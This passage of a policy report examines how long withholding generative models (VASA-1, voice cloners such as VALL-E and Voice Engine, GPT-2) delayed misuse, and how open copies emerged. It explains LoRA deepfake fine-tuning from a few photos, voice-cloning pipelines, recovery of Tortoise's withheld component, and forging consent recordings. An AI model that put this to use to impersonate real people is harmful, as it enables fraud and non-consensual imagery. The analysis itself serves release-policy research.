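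How long the decision delayed an attacker therefore depends on the attack. Someone who wanted to post a fake speech had to wait about two months for a good downloadable tool, and someone who wanted to impersonate a colleague on a live video call had to wait perhaps nine. Both figures are upper limits that assume Microsoft would otherwise have published the weights, and it may well not have. Alibaba published no code for EMO, a similar system it showed in February 2024, and companies often keep such work private for commercial reasons.

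Microsoft later used VASA-1 in Portraits, a Copilot feature that animates a face while the user talks to it, which it began testing in the autumn of 2025. Users choose from stylised faces that Microsoft supplies and cannot upload a photograph of someone they know. This restriction, one of those Ovadya had recommended, is probably the most concrete result of Microsoft's caution. Research on talking faces has continued elsewhere, sometimes with warnings. *Seeing Speech* (2026), on animating three-dimensional faces from speech, lists deepfakes among its risks and proposes detection tools and responsible release. *MUTE* (2026) presents a method for protecting voice recordings from people who would use them to animate a talking head.

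### Deepfake models for download

By the time Microsoft withheld VASA-1, most people who wanted a fake photograph of someone could use a text-to-image model, which produces a picture from a written description, instead of a face-swapping program. Stability AI released the weights of one such model, Stable Diffusion, in 2022, and Black Forest Labs followed with Flux in August 2024. Users can train either model further on a private person's photographs so that it can depict that person, although neither is designed to do so.

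The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose one layer of the model contains a table of weights W with 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, about 9.4 million numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow tables, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the user trains about 98,000 numbers, or 1% as many. The resulting file is small and easy to share, and anyone with the original model can add it to their copy.

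Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) report in *Deepfakes on Demand* that 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can be enough to make a deepfake model. On Civitai, a website for sharing image models, they counted 34,439 models that their creators had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads in total. The first appeared in November 2022, and users uploaded almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone.

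A total of 2,804 people had uploaded at least one of these models. Half had shared only one, and one user had shared 975. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a separate sample, where the researchers checked names and descriptions by hand, 96% of the 2,083 deepfake models depicted women. The counts exclude privately shared models, and downloads do not show how many images anyone made. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not run the models.

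They also compared Civitai with Hugging Face, a more general site for sharing models. Hugging Face prohibited content that depicted people without their explicit consent. Civitai prohibited sexual or suggestive images of real people on its pages, but its rules did not clearly cover models that could make such images.

| Share of models that were deepfake models | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
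| Stable Diffusion variants | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux variants | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

Hugging Face had stricter rules and fewer deepfake models than Civitai, but the rules may not be the reason. The two sites attract different users, and the Civitai sample contained only LoRA files, the most common format for deepfakes. Hugging Face's 186 Flux models also suggest that it mostly waited for complaints before removing anything.

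A comparison within Civitai is more convincing. The site strictly prohibited photorealistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make them. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and was removing another five to ten models a month. The technology and website were the same as for the celebrity models, but this material is illegal in most countries and Civitai enforced its rule before anyone complained. Such models may still have circulated privately.

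The law on sexual deepfakes of adults was much weaker at the start of 2025. Britain had banned sharing them but not yet making them, and the United States had only state laws. The EU's AI Act required providers to mark synthetic content, which does little for someone humiliated by an openly fake image. In May 2025, the United States adopted the Take It Down Act. It made it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including those made with AI, without consent, and gave websites a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a request.

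The Act covers images, not the models that produce them, but within days Civitai banned all models and images of real people. Researchers had warned about deepfakes for seven years, and Hawkins and colleagues had published their counts that same spring, so publicity may have contributed. But the reasons Civitai gave were the new legislation and the demands of payment companies, which it relied on to collect payments from users.

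The ban closed the largest public collection of such models, but users still had copies. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that they had uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face, whose policy already prohibited them.

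## Voice cloning

Voice cloning generates new speech in a particular person's voice. Since 2023 it has needed as little as three seconds of recorded speech, whereas the deepfake models on Civitai needed about 20 photographs of a person. It can give people back a voice they lost to illness or help a fraudster pass for somebody's boss or child. Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI have all built cloning systems that they kept from the public. After about a year, people could download something roughly similar to Microsoft's and OpenAI's systems. Both companies' caution shows more clearly in the cloning services they now sell, for which they ask for a recording of the speaker's consent.

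### How the software copies a voice

A cloning system has to turn a sample of someone's speech into numbers that capture how the speaker sounds, generate a compressed version of new speech from those numbers and a text, and decode that into sound.

*Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018), from the Chinese company Baidu, compared the two main ways of capturing a speaker's voice at the time. In speaker adaptation, the developer trains an existing speech model further on the new person's recordings. In speaker encoding, a separate network converts the recordings into a list of numbers, and the speech model stays the same. Adaptation sounded slightly better, but encoding took much less time and memory.

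Microsoft's VALL-E used the compressed recording itself as the description of the voice. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, describe the steps:

1. An audio compression program divides the sample into 75 frames a second and represents each frame by eight codes, chosen from lists of 1,024. The first code gives a rough version of the sound, and each of the others corrects some of the remaining error. Three seconds of speech become 1,800 codes.
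2. A language model receives the text, spelled out as speech sounds, and the first code of each frame in the sample. It predicts the first code of the next frame, adds it to the sequence and repeats this until the sentence is finished.
3. A second model fills in the other seven codes.
4. The compression program's decoder turns the codes into sound.

Wang and colleagues trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of audiobooks read by about 7,000 people. The reader seldom changes in the middle of a passage, so a model that predicts the next code well has to continue in the same voice. To check where the voice came from, they removed the sample from the first model's input. A speech recogniser still got 5.9% of the words wrong, but the automatic score for similarity to the speaker fell from 0.585 to 0.236. VALL-E also copied the room's echo and the speaker's mood.

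According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), Voice Engine generates speech by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step until the result is close to how the person in a 15-second sample would say the text. It needs no further training for a new speaker.

Sample length alone is a poor measure of progress. Luong and Yamagishi (2020), in *NAUTILUS*, cloned voices from five minutes of speech, a hundred times as much as VALL-E used. But Wang and colleagues point out that systems from 2018 already did well with three seconds if the speaker resembled those in the training data. The hard part was cloning unfamiliar voices. Longer samples still help. For the Turkish system in *Alania-2* (2026), similarity rose from 0.56 with five seconds of speech to about 0.65 with 20 to 30 seconds.

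### Withheld systems and what people could download

In November 2016 Adobe demonstrated VoCo, a program for editing a recording by typing new words into its transcript. It needed about 20 minutes of the person's speech. The demonstration alarmed people who feared forged recordings, and Adobe never sold the program, though it is unclear whether the reason was ethics, quality or business. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *VoiceCraft* that early editors of this type generated the new words without taking the surrounding speech into account, so the joins sounded unnatural. Their system, also called VoiceCraft, mostly solved this problem. Listeners found its edited recordings at least as natural as the originals 56% of the time, and anyone could download the model's weights.

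A downloadable editor of VoiceCraft's quality did not appear until March 2024, more than seven years after VoCo. The audio company Descript had already introduced a similar feature for customers' own voices by 2020.

VALL-E has a closer match in XTTS, which the German company Coqui released in September 2023. Microsoft had published a paper and recordings for VALL-E that January, but no weights. The paper warns of impersonation and suggests building a detector, but it does not say that Microsoft would withhold the model for that reason. Gölge (2023), in *XTTS implementation*, added the XTTS code to a public repository on 8 September. VALL-E worked only in English, while Casanova, Davis and colleagues (2024) report in *XTTS* that Coqui's model works in 16 languages. They tested it with voice samples of three to eight seconds.

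Whether XTTS was really a substitute depends on the purpose. Peng and colleagues paid online workers to rate several systems on a scale from 1 to 5, using samples of about three seconds:

| | Naturalness | Similarity to the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| VALL-E, rebuilt by outsiders | 3.86 | 4.07 |
| XTTS, second version | 3.96 | 3.44 |
| VoiceCraft | 4.17 | 4.34 |
| Real recordings | 4.48 | 4.44 |

XTTS sounded about as natural as VALL-E but much less like the speaker, and an impersonator cares about similarity. VoiceCraft was the first model in this test to match VALL-E on similarity, and it came 14 months after VALL-E, compared with eight for XTTS. This comparison is shaky because Peng and colleagues had to use an open-source reconstruction of VALL-E, which they trained on 9,000 hours of speech instead of 60,000. Microsoft's original may have been better. In Microsoft's own tests, with different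 raters, it scored 4.38 for similarity, compared with 4.5 for real recordings.

Another public option was OpenVoice, which the company MyShell and its partners released around the end of 2023. It can give an existing recording another person's voice. In late 2024, *Zero-shot Voice Conversion with Diffusion Transformers* still treated it as one of two leading open systems, but no ratings compare it directly with VALL-E or Voice Engine.

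OpenAI had built Voice Engine by late 2022. It used the model in ChatGPT from September 2023, and two months later it offered developers six preset voices, each made from a 15-second recording by a professional actor, but restricted the option to add new voices. On 29 March 2024, OpenAI announced in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* that it was testing this option with a few partners but would not release it widely, because of the risk of misuse in an election year. One partner, a hospital institute, had restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour from the soundtrack of a school video.

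VoiceCraft had come out eight days earlier. The Decoder's *Open-source voice cloning model "Voice Craft" steamrolls over OpenAI's ethical concerns* concluded that VoiceCraft undermined OpenAI's case for restricting Voice Engine, and noted that it was not the first public model of its kind.

Microsoft followed with VALL-E 2 in June 2024. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) report that it outscored real recordings on two standard collections of speech. A clone can be more similar to the sample than another recording of the same person is, because people do not always sound the same. The researchers call the model "purely a research project" and say Microsoft has no plans to give the public access. Outsiders therefore cannot test it against a public model, so it is not known when one caught up.

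| Date | System | Access | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Adobe VoCo | Demonstration only | About 20 minutes |
| April 2022 | Tortoise | Public, except for one part | At least three 10-second clips |
| January 2023 | VALL-E | Paper and recordings | 3 seconds |
| September 2023 | XTTS | Public | 3 to 8 seconds in tests |
| About the end of 2023 | OpenVoice | Public | A short clip |
| 21 March 2024 | VoiceCraft | Public | 3 seconds |
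| 29 March 2024 | Voice Engine | Selected partners | 15 seconds |
| June 2024 | VALL-E 2 | Paper and recordings | A short clip |
| August 2025 | VibeVoice | Public, then partly withdrawn | A short clip |
| May 2026 | X-Voice | Public | A short clip |
| October 2026 | Fish Audio Drama 3 | Public | A short clip |

In April 2025, *ClonEval* (Christop, Kuczyński and Kubis, 2025) referred to a growing number of open alternatives to VALL-E, and there are now many. The *X-Voice* paper (2026) reports that this open model, which has 0.4 billion parameters and speaks 30 languages, matches or beats commercial models several times its size. The *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026) presents what is probably the largest open-weight speech model so far. In five languages, including English, the model made fewer errors than every system it was compared with, though this measures the accuracy of the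 words more than that of the voice.

Voice cloning can also be added to an existing model. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) describes how one extra layer and a fairly short round of training turned a video-generation model into a voice cloner that beat five specialised systems on similarity to the speaker. A developer who publishes a video model may therefore also be publishing most of a voice cloner.

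### Reading the gaps

The short gaps do not show that closed systems prompted the open ones. VoiceCraft came out before the Voice Engine preview, so it cannot have been a response to it. XTTS grew out of Tortoise, a public model older than VALL-E. Microsoft's paper did help VoiceCraft, which uses the same general approach of predicting audio codes, but it did so by describing a method that Microsoft had never tried to keep secret.

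Voice models were also fairly cheap to train. Few groups had the computing power to train GPT-3, but Peng and colleagues trained VoiceCraft in about two weeks on four graphics cards. Casanova and colleagues also used four for XTTS, and VALL-E itself took 16. A university laboratory can afford that, so a company that withholds a voice model should expect a much shorter head start than one that withholds a large language model.

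It is harder to say whether OpenAI's restriction protected anyone. By March 2024 a determined impersonator did not need Voice Engine. ElevenLabs had been selling hosted cloning since the previous year, and in January 2024 somebody had used a clone of President Biden's voice in robocalls to voters. But OpenAI could have added voice cloning to ChatGPT, making it available to a vast number of people who would never install VoiceCraft. These people are the opportunists in Commey's model, and withholding the tool may well have stopped some of them, though nobody has measured how many.

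OpenAI's partners could find substitutes too. HeyGen, a video company, used Voice Engine in 2024 to translate customers' videos while keeping the customers' own voices. *HeyGen Voice* (2026) described the company's own voice-cloning model. Listeners found it about as natural as ElevenLabs' latest model and clearer, though a little less similar to the speaker.

### The case for releasing VoiceCraft

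Peng and colleagues write that people could use VoiceCraft for fraud or misinformation with only a few seconds of someone's speech, and that anyone deploying it should take precautions. They still published the code and weights, mainly because other researchers could then study the model, find its weaknesses and develop countermeasures faster, and because the team was itself working on watermarks and methods for detecting synthetic speech.

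Later research gives the first reason some support. *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of fake videos for testing detectors, got its voices from four cloning models, including the open-source Qwen3-TTS. Detection researchers who depended on Microsoft or OpenAI for samples would have less variety and need permission. They would also find it harder to test how well a detector works when a forger changes the model's settings.

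Still, this only shows that detection researchers benefit. Impersonators got the model on the same day, and detectors don't protect anyone until a bank or phone company installs them. As with synthetic faces, the team could have given detection researchers finished clips, or shared the weights with those who applied. The paper discusses neither option. Its argument was weaker in 2024 than it would have been for a first release, but one more release probably did less harm by then too.

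### James Betker and the missing part of Tortoise

James Betker built Tortoise at home on eight gaming graphics cards and published it in April 2022. He writes in the ethics section of the program's page, *TorToiSe*, that the quality of its output had made him wonder whether the project was ethical. He gave several reasons for releasing it. It was mainly good at reading books and poetry, he had not trained it on the voices of public figures, and its imitations of them would not fool most people. He also supplied a program for recognising its output. Finally, he argued that if a hobbyist could build it on a roughly $15,000 computer, any company or state could too, so it was better for people to know.

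But Betker withheld his training method for Tortoise and one of the model's components. As the pseudonymous developer 152334h explained in *Why can't TorToiSe be fine-tuned?*, the component converts recordings during training into whole numbers from 0 to 8,191, which the rest of the model learns to predict. Users can generate speech without it, but they need it to train Tortoise further on one person's voice. Betker said this further training was what made convincing deepfakes possible, and he described withholding the component as "my way of de-weaponizing it, to an extent".

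The obvious workaround was to train a new component, but it would have assigned the numbers differently, so the rest of Tortoise could not have used them. A user would probably have had to retrain nearly everything. The only person known to have trained Tortoise further, using recordings of a podcast host, had declined to explain how. 152334h congratulated Betker on the ingenious protection.

Five days later, in 2023, 152334h announced working training code in *Why can TorToiSe be fine-tuned?* Betker had uploaded the component to Hugging Face and then deleted it, but the site keeps old versions of files, and somebody found it there. Getting the training to work took about six hours. It is unclear when Betker deleted the file, and therefore how long the protection lasted.

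For a while, one person made a specific misuse harder while leaving the rest of the program usable. The arrangement failed because of a mistake in carrying it out, but it would probably have lost most of its value by the end of 2023 anyway. Casanova and colleagues trained their own version of the component for XTTS, following Betker's published design. Further training on about ten minutes of someone's speech raised XTTS's similarity score from 0.59 to 0.72. The abstract of Betker's May 2023 paper, *Better speech synthesis through scaling*, stated that all of Tortoise's code and weights were public.

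### Microsoft's recall of VibeVoice

Fourteen months after deciding not to release VALL-E 2, Microsoft published VibeVoice, a speech model that can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers and can clone their voices from samples. According to dated notices on its *VibeVoice* (2025) page, Microsoft released the model on 25 August 2025 and removed the code on 5 September, after finding people using it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft did not say what those uses were.

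An earlier version of the notice, which survives in a copy of the project, was more ambitious. In it, Microsoft (2025) said it had disabled the page until it was confident that such use was "no longer possible". That condition was never realistic, because the licence allowed anyone to copy and redistribute the program. On 4 September, the day the original disappeared, vibevoice-community (2025) posted a backup. It offers the code, links to the larger of the two original models, and has added tools for training VibeVoice on a new voice. Microsoft's recall was also incomplete. In 2026 its *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face still listed the smaller model's weights, with a displayed count of about 35,000 downloads.

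The recall may have deterred people who looked no further than Microsoft's page for the program. It had a more lasting effect on the next model, a faster one for live speech that Microsoft released in December 2025 with preset voices. According to the community project, Microsoft removed the parts of the model needed for cloning, so users cannot restore cloning by changing a few lines of code, as they could if a filter blocked it. This is close to Betker's idea, and this time nobody seems to have found the missing parts. But the older model is still available, so an impersonator has little reason to look for them.

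### Consent checks, watermarks and blocked voices

In its 2024 preview, OpenAI required partners to get the speaker's explicit consent and to tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. Partners could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored its use. For any wider release, it also wanted a check that the speaker was knowingly adding their voice and a blocklist to prevent clones that sounded too much like prominent people.

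OpenAI now offers custom voices made from recordings, but only to eligible customers, who must go through its sales team. Its terms as of October 2026 allow 20 such voices per organisation. For each one, the customer uploads a sample of up to 60 seconds (30 in an earlier version, OpenAI's *Text to speech*) and a second recording in which the same person reads a fixed sentence of consent. The system rejects recordings that depart from the script or whose voices don't match. Any API customer can also generate a new voice from a written description, but may not ask for an imitation of a named person.

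The first of OpenAI's two safeguards has thus become part of the product. The second, a list of blocked voices, isn't in the terms, although OpenAI may have one that it doesn't advertise. The first safeguard is a fairly clear case of a developer's caution changing a system, because OpenAI named it publicly before selling the service. The company also had a commercial reason to adopt it, since it could face lawsuits over voices cloned without consent.

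Other companies have similar rules. Microsoft requires a recording in which the speaker gives their own name and the name of the company that will use the voice. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lets only customers on an enterprise plan use voice cloning through its programming interface.

A forger can generate a fixed consent sentence with another voice cloner. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) proposes a stricter check called a "consent gate". A language model writes a new sentence each time, which names the cloning model and adds a remark about, say, the weather. The speaker must read it into a microphone and cannot upload a file. Cloning starts only if a speech recogniser confirms the words, and the system can then use the same recording as its sample. The new sentence rules out old recordings, but Hugging Face admits that a person could still produce it with other software.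 OpenAI's published procedure requires neither a new sentence nor a live microphone, so it probably relies a good deal on the sales team to keep forgers out. However, anyone who can forge the consent recording already has a working clone of the voice and would gain only a better one.

Users who download a model can try to remove its watermark, a weakness that discouraged the face-swapping project from using one. Microsoft still added an inaudible watermark to VibeVoice's output. It also said it logged requests to look for abuse, but people who run the model on their own computers have no reason to send Microsoft their logs.

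Not all hosted services checked for consent. In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports examined six companies that sold voice cloning. At four of them, including ElevenLabs, it found no technical barrier to cloning someone's voice without their knowledge. In most cases users only had to tick a box saying they had the right to use the voice. Descript and Resemble AI had made cloning without consent harder.

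## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

In 2019 OpenAI tried to slow the spread of GPT-2, a program that writes text. It published only a small version when it announced GPT-2 on 14 February. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, 264 days after the announcement. OpenAI wanted time to watch for misuse, and it also hoped that other laboratories would start to weigh such risks before publishing. Several groups did hold back similar models, including one that thought the fears were exaggerated, but two students released a copy of the full model in August.

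### What GPT-2 could do

GPT-2 continues any text it receives. It gives each possible next word a probability, picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least a few upvotes.

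GPT-2's writing was unusually coherent for the time. When OpenAI's researchers gave it two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it wrote a news story that included a biologist from the University of La Paz. On popular subjects such as Brexit, about half its attempts were reasonable. It did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. It published the smallest model, code for generating text and a paper on the method, but withheld the training code, the dataset and the larger models' weights. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the full model, but hoped that fewer organisations could do so at first, which would give the field time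 to discuss the implications.

*Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, draws on interviews to reconstruct how OpenAI reached this decision. Staff played with the model during 2018 and called it "deep fakes for text". Some colleagues urged them not to release it before the American elections that November. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the decision was also symbolic. He expected much more powerful models within a few years and wanted the field to get used to withholding models before it became important to do so. In January 2019, Google named generating long, realistic articles as an exciting use for a related model, and OpenAI wanted to draw attention to the risks before others started promoting the technology.

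### The four steps

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it released the second model. Larger models generally write more coherent text, so releasing smaller models first let OpenAI study how people used a weaker model before it released a stronger one.

| 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its news stories, out of 10 | Released with it |
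|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million (first given as 117 million) | Not reported | Paper on the method |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Sample texts from all four models, simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | Report, template for sharing models with researchers |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | Better detector, updated report |

The credibility scores come from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University, one of four research groups that got early access to the larger models. They first had GPT-2 continue a New York Times article and picked out the most readable results. For these scores, they used an automated process, which is closer to how a spammer would work. Readers rated each story's clarity, accuracy and believability. The larger models made fewer errors, but readers often explained errors away if the story seemed plausible, so this mattered less than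 one might expect.

The last increase in model size, from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters, added only 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the increase before it. OpenAI cited this small difference in its November announcement as a reason for releasing the full model. This is the clearest case of research done during the delay influencing what OpenAI did next.

Another partner, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. The resulting models could produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI reported this and released the full model anyway.

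OpenAI also tested whether software could recognise GPT-2's writing. A simple program that compares the frequencies of words and word pairs was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest; guessing would score 50%. When GPT-2 chose only from its 40 most probable words at each step, which makes its text less varied, those figures rose to 97% and 93%. By November, a more sophisticated detector identified the largest model's text with about 95% accuracy.

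Accuracy of 95% is less useful than it sounds. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts on a website are synthetic, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of both the synthetic and the genuine posts. It would catch 95 fakes but also flag 495 genuine posts, so about five in six of the posts it flagged would be genuine. When OpenAI released the third model in August, it estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

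### Looking for misuse

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI watched for misuse between stages of the release. OpenAI divided possible offenders into unskilled people, moderately skilled programmers who might build a tool for spam, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. It then monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns.

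OpenAI found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly by people who understood little about machine learning, and this had declined by mid-May. It attributed the talk to press coverage of its announcement, so the warning seems to have drawn the interest of some of the people it warned about. None of the people OpenAI observed had written code for an attack. By November, OpenAI had seen "minimal evidence of misuse".

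This method would mainly catch amateurs. Solaiman and colleagues admit that skilled criminals and governments are much harder to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The result also can't show that withholding the full model prevented anything. Anyone could download the 774-million-parameter model from August, and OpenAI found no misuse of that model either, so GPT-2 may not have been very useful to spammers.

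Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director, later became more doubtful about such forecasts. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him as saying that forecasters have a poor record of predicting the timing, scale and severity of harms from AI. Clark thought that the predicted harms would still occur eventually, provided the forecast rested on a good understanding of the technology.

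### Two attempts to copy the model

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, tried to reproduce the full GPT-2 model, and so did Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two students at Brown University. Google gave both projects free computing power.

| | Leahy | Gokaslan and Cohen |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 6 June 2019 | 22 August 2019 |
| Value of computing | About $43,000 | About $50,000 for one model, $500,000 for the whole project |
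| Quality | Far below the full GPT-2 | Slightly below the full GPT-2 |
| Contact with OpenAI | An hour's conversation | Emails without a reply |
| Decision | Withheld | Published |

Leahy had never worked with this type of model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimates that he spent 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. He promised to release the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and he told Shevlane that the mystery around GPT-2 had made copying it more attractive.

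OpenAI responded quickly. Clark and two of the researchers who built GPT-2 spoke to Leahy for an hour, and Clark told him more about disinformation campaigns than OpenAI had published. Leahy thought better of OpenAI after the call but was still inclined to release.

Leahy then heard a different argument from Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of very advanced AI. Shlegeris conceded that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little harm. But he thought developers of more dangerous systems would one day need to take their time over safety, which would be easier if the field already respected such caution. This persuaded Leahy, who did not want to become the famous example of breaking that norm. On 13 June, a week after his first announcement, he wrote in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that researchers should be able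 to delay a release without fear of ridicule.

By then he also knew that his copy was poor. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the full GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6 and Leahy's model 109. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. In his *Addendum*, he guessed that his model was less dangerous than even the smallest GPT-2, although somebody might have saved computing time by starting from it. The appeal therefore changed his decision but kept almost nothing from the public. A weak model was also easier to withhold, and some commenters at the time called the gesture purely symbolic.

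The case is still useful evidence of how persuasion can work. Leahy was identifiable, had asked for counterarguments, and heard from people he respected. He got their attention only by issuing a public ultimatum; Shlegeris later confirmed that he would not have spoken to Leahy without it. The experience did not turn Leahy against open models in general. In 2020 he helped found EleutherAI, which later published GPT-NeoX-20B.

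In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues took the opposite view, that responsible researchers should release the model. They reasoned that if two master's students with no experience in language modelling could copy GPT-2, many others could too, so secrecy offered little protection. They also thought large language models were the best tools for detecting synthetic text, so publishing one would help defenders.

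The students adapted the public code of Grover, a model that generates fake news, and collected their own set of web pages from Reddit links. They trained ten models with different settings, and the first was the best. According to Shevlane, it scored slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the 774-million-parameter version. Gokaslan told him that a patient person could have done the work in a little over a month for under $10,000.

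Gokaslan and Cohen had emailed technical questions to some of GPT-2's developers but got no answer, and they did not consult OpenAI's policy staff. Nobody seems to have argued for restraint with them in person, as Shlegeris had with Leahy. His argument might not have persuaded them, because it was about respecting other people's caution, and they believed that publishing was safer.

Google had a commercial reason to help, since it wanted researchers to publish work that used its own type of AI chip. At the time, it was much easier to write code to train such models for these chips. Gokaslan recalled that the Google team was happy to help but asked the students to release the model quietly, because Leahy's announcement had drawn so much attention. While OpenAI was asking the field for restraint, a much larger company was giving away the computing power that made copying affordable.

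### Who followed OpenAI's lead

In August OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most developers of similar models temporarily kept the largest versions private, though not always because they agreed with OpenAI about the danger. Hugging Face promised in May not to release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One of its staff told Shevlane this was partly out of fairness, since the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2. AI21, an Israeli company, thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news but followed OpenAI's policy out of respect for colleagues. The chip maker NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code, which encourages people to buy its chips. It kept the weights private to avoid bad publicity, according to Shevlane's source at OpenAI.

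The team behind Grover, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, also held back its largest model at first, but it published all the training code and sent the weights to researchers who asked by email. The lead developer, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that he vetted these researchers only by looking up their names on Google. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 that let users specify the style of a text, such as that of a conspiracy theory forum. The Grover team published its largest model the same month, explaining that similar models were already available.

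This was considerable cooperation for a field with hundreds of competing groups and no means of enforcement, but one group's release was enough to end the delay.

Shevlane calls the staged release a "partial success" that postponed public access to a comparable model by about four to seven months. Gokaslan and Cohen published their copy 189 days after OpenAI's announcement, which is within that range. The staged release probably caused most of this wait. OpenAI had no text generator to sell in 2019 and had published the weights of GPT-2's predecessor, so it would presumably have published GPT-2's too if it had not been worried. However, the wait was for a fairly modest improvement. By the time Gokaslan and Cohen's copy appeared, OpenAI had already released a model whose stories readers found nearly as credible.

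OpenAI waited another 75 days before releasing the full model. It explained in its November announcement that it had kept to its plan even though others had released larger models, because it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release. One of its staff admitted to Shevlane that the copies had contributed to the decision to publish.

### Publicity and access for researchers

Many machine learning researchers thought OpenAI was trying to attract attention. A review of 2019 by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts their criticism with the mostly positive reaction of people who work on AI policy. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 must be dangerous because its perplexity on a collection of Wikipedia articles was 0.8 lower than the previous record.

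The joke has a point, since GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of existing models. But on the test that Leahy's copy did badly on, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and the previous record was 99. The test requires a model to keep track of a whole passage, and that ability makes a fake article convincing. Shevlane also points out that any laboratory that wants to justify withholding a model has to say the model can do something new, which researchers will hear as a claim to scientific credit.

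Clark replied that the field needed practice. He told MIT Technology Review, in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), that people who build far more capable systems will want historical examples of how to handle risky research, and that OpenAI was creating one. This answers the charge that the exercise was pointless but not the charge that it was good advertising, and it could easily have been both practice and advertising. In the same article, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute, praised the gradual release but questioned "all the fanfare".

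Cohen argued that OpenAI's secrecy slowed research on countermeasures, such as detection, more than it slowed copying. Zellers agreed, saying the biggest danger was leaving defenders without a model to study. His team had found that its text generator, Grover, recognised its own fake articles with 92% accuracy, and took this as a reason to release such generators.

Solaiman and colleagues accepted that publication has benefits but replied that it also enables misuse and that detectors can fail. They had some evidence for their position. Their best detector used RoBERTa, a model not designed to write text, and it beat detectors of the same size built from GPT-2. Training it required examples of GPT-2's writing, which OpenAI had been publishing since May, but not GPT-2's weights.

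In one of OpenAI's tests, detection accuracy fell to 76% after the generator received extra training on Amazon reviews. Outsiders could run such experiments on the full model only as partners, under a contract that required them to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds. So the critics were right that withholding the full model hindered research, although the samples and smaller models reduced the problem.

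*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, later proposed that a neutral board should decide who gets early access to a model. Researchers would then not have to worry about losing access over an unflattering result.

### Did publication norms change?

CSET observed that the field did not agree on firm rules in 2019. In October, Google published the weights of T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, before OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion. But Shevlane reports that Google, Microsoft and Facebook also quietly decided against releasing various models because of the risks.

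Staged release remained a known option but did not become standard. Stability AI planned a similar release for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, offering hosted access first and the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that somebody leaked the weights after 12 days. OpenAI dropped the method with GPT-3, whose weights it never published.

Ben Cottier's study of GPT-3-like models, the source of several estimates of copying time earlier on, shows what became normal in the next two years. Among the nine models in the study:

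- Developers almost always published the design and the hyperparameters.
- Five of the nine came without their training code.
- Only GPT-NeoX-20B came with its complete training dataset.
- No model comparable to GPT-3 came with its weights before OPT-175B.

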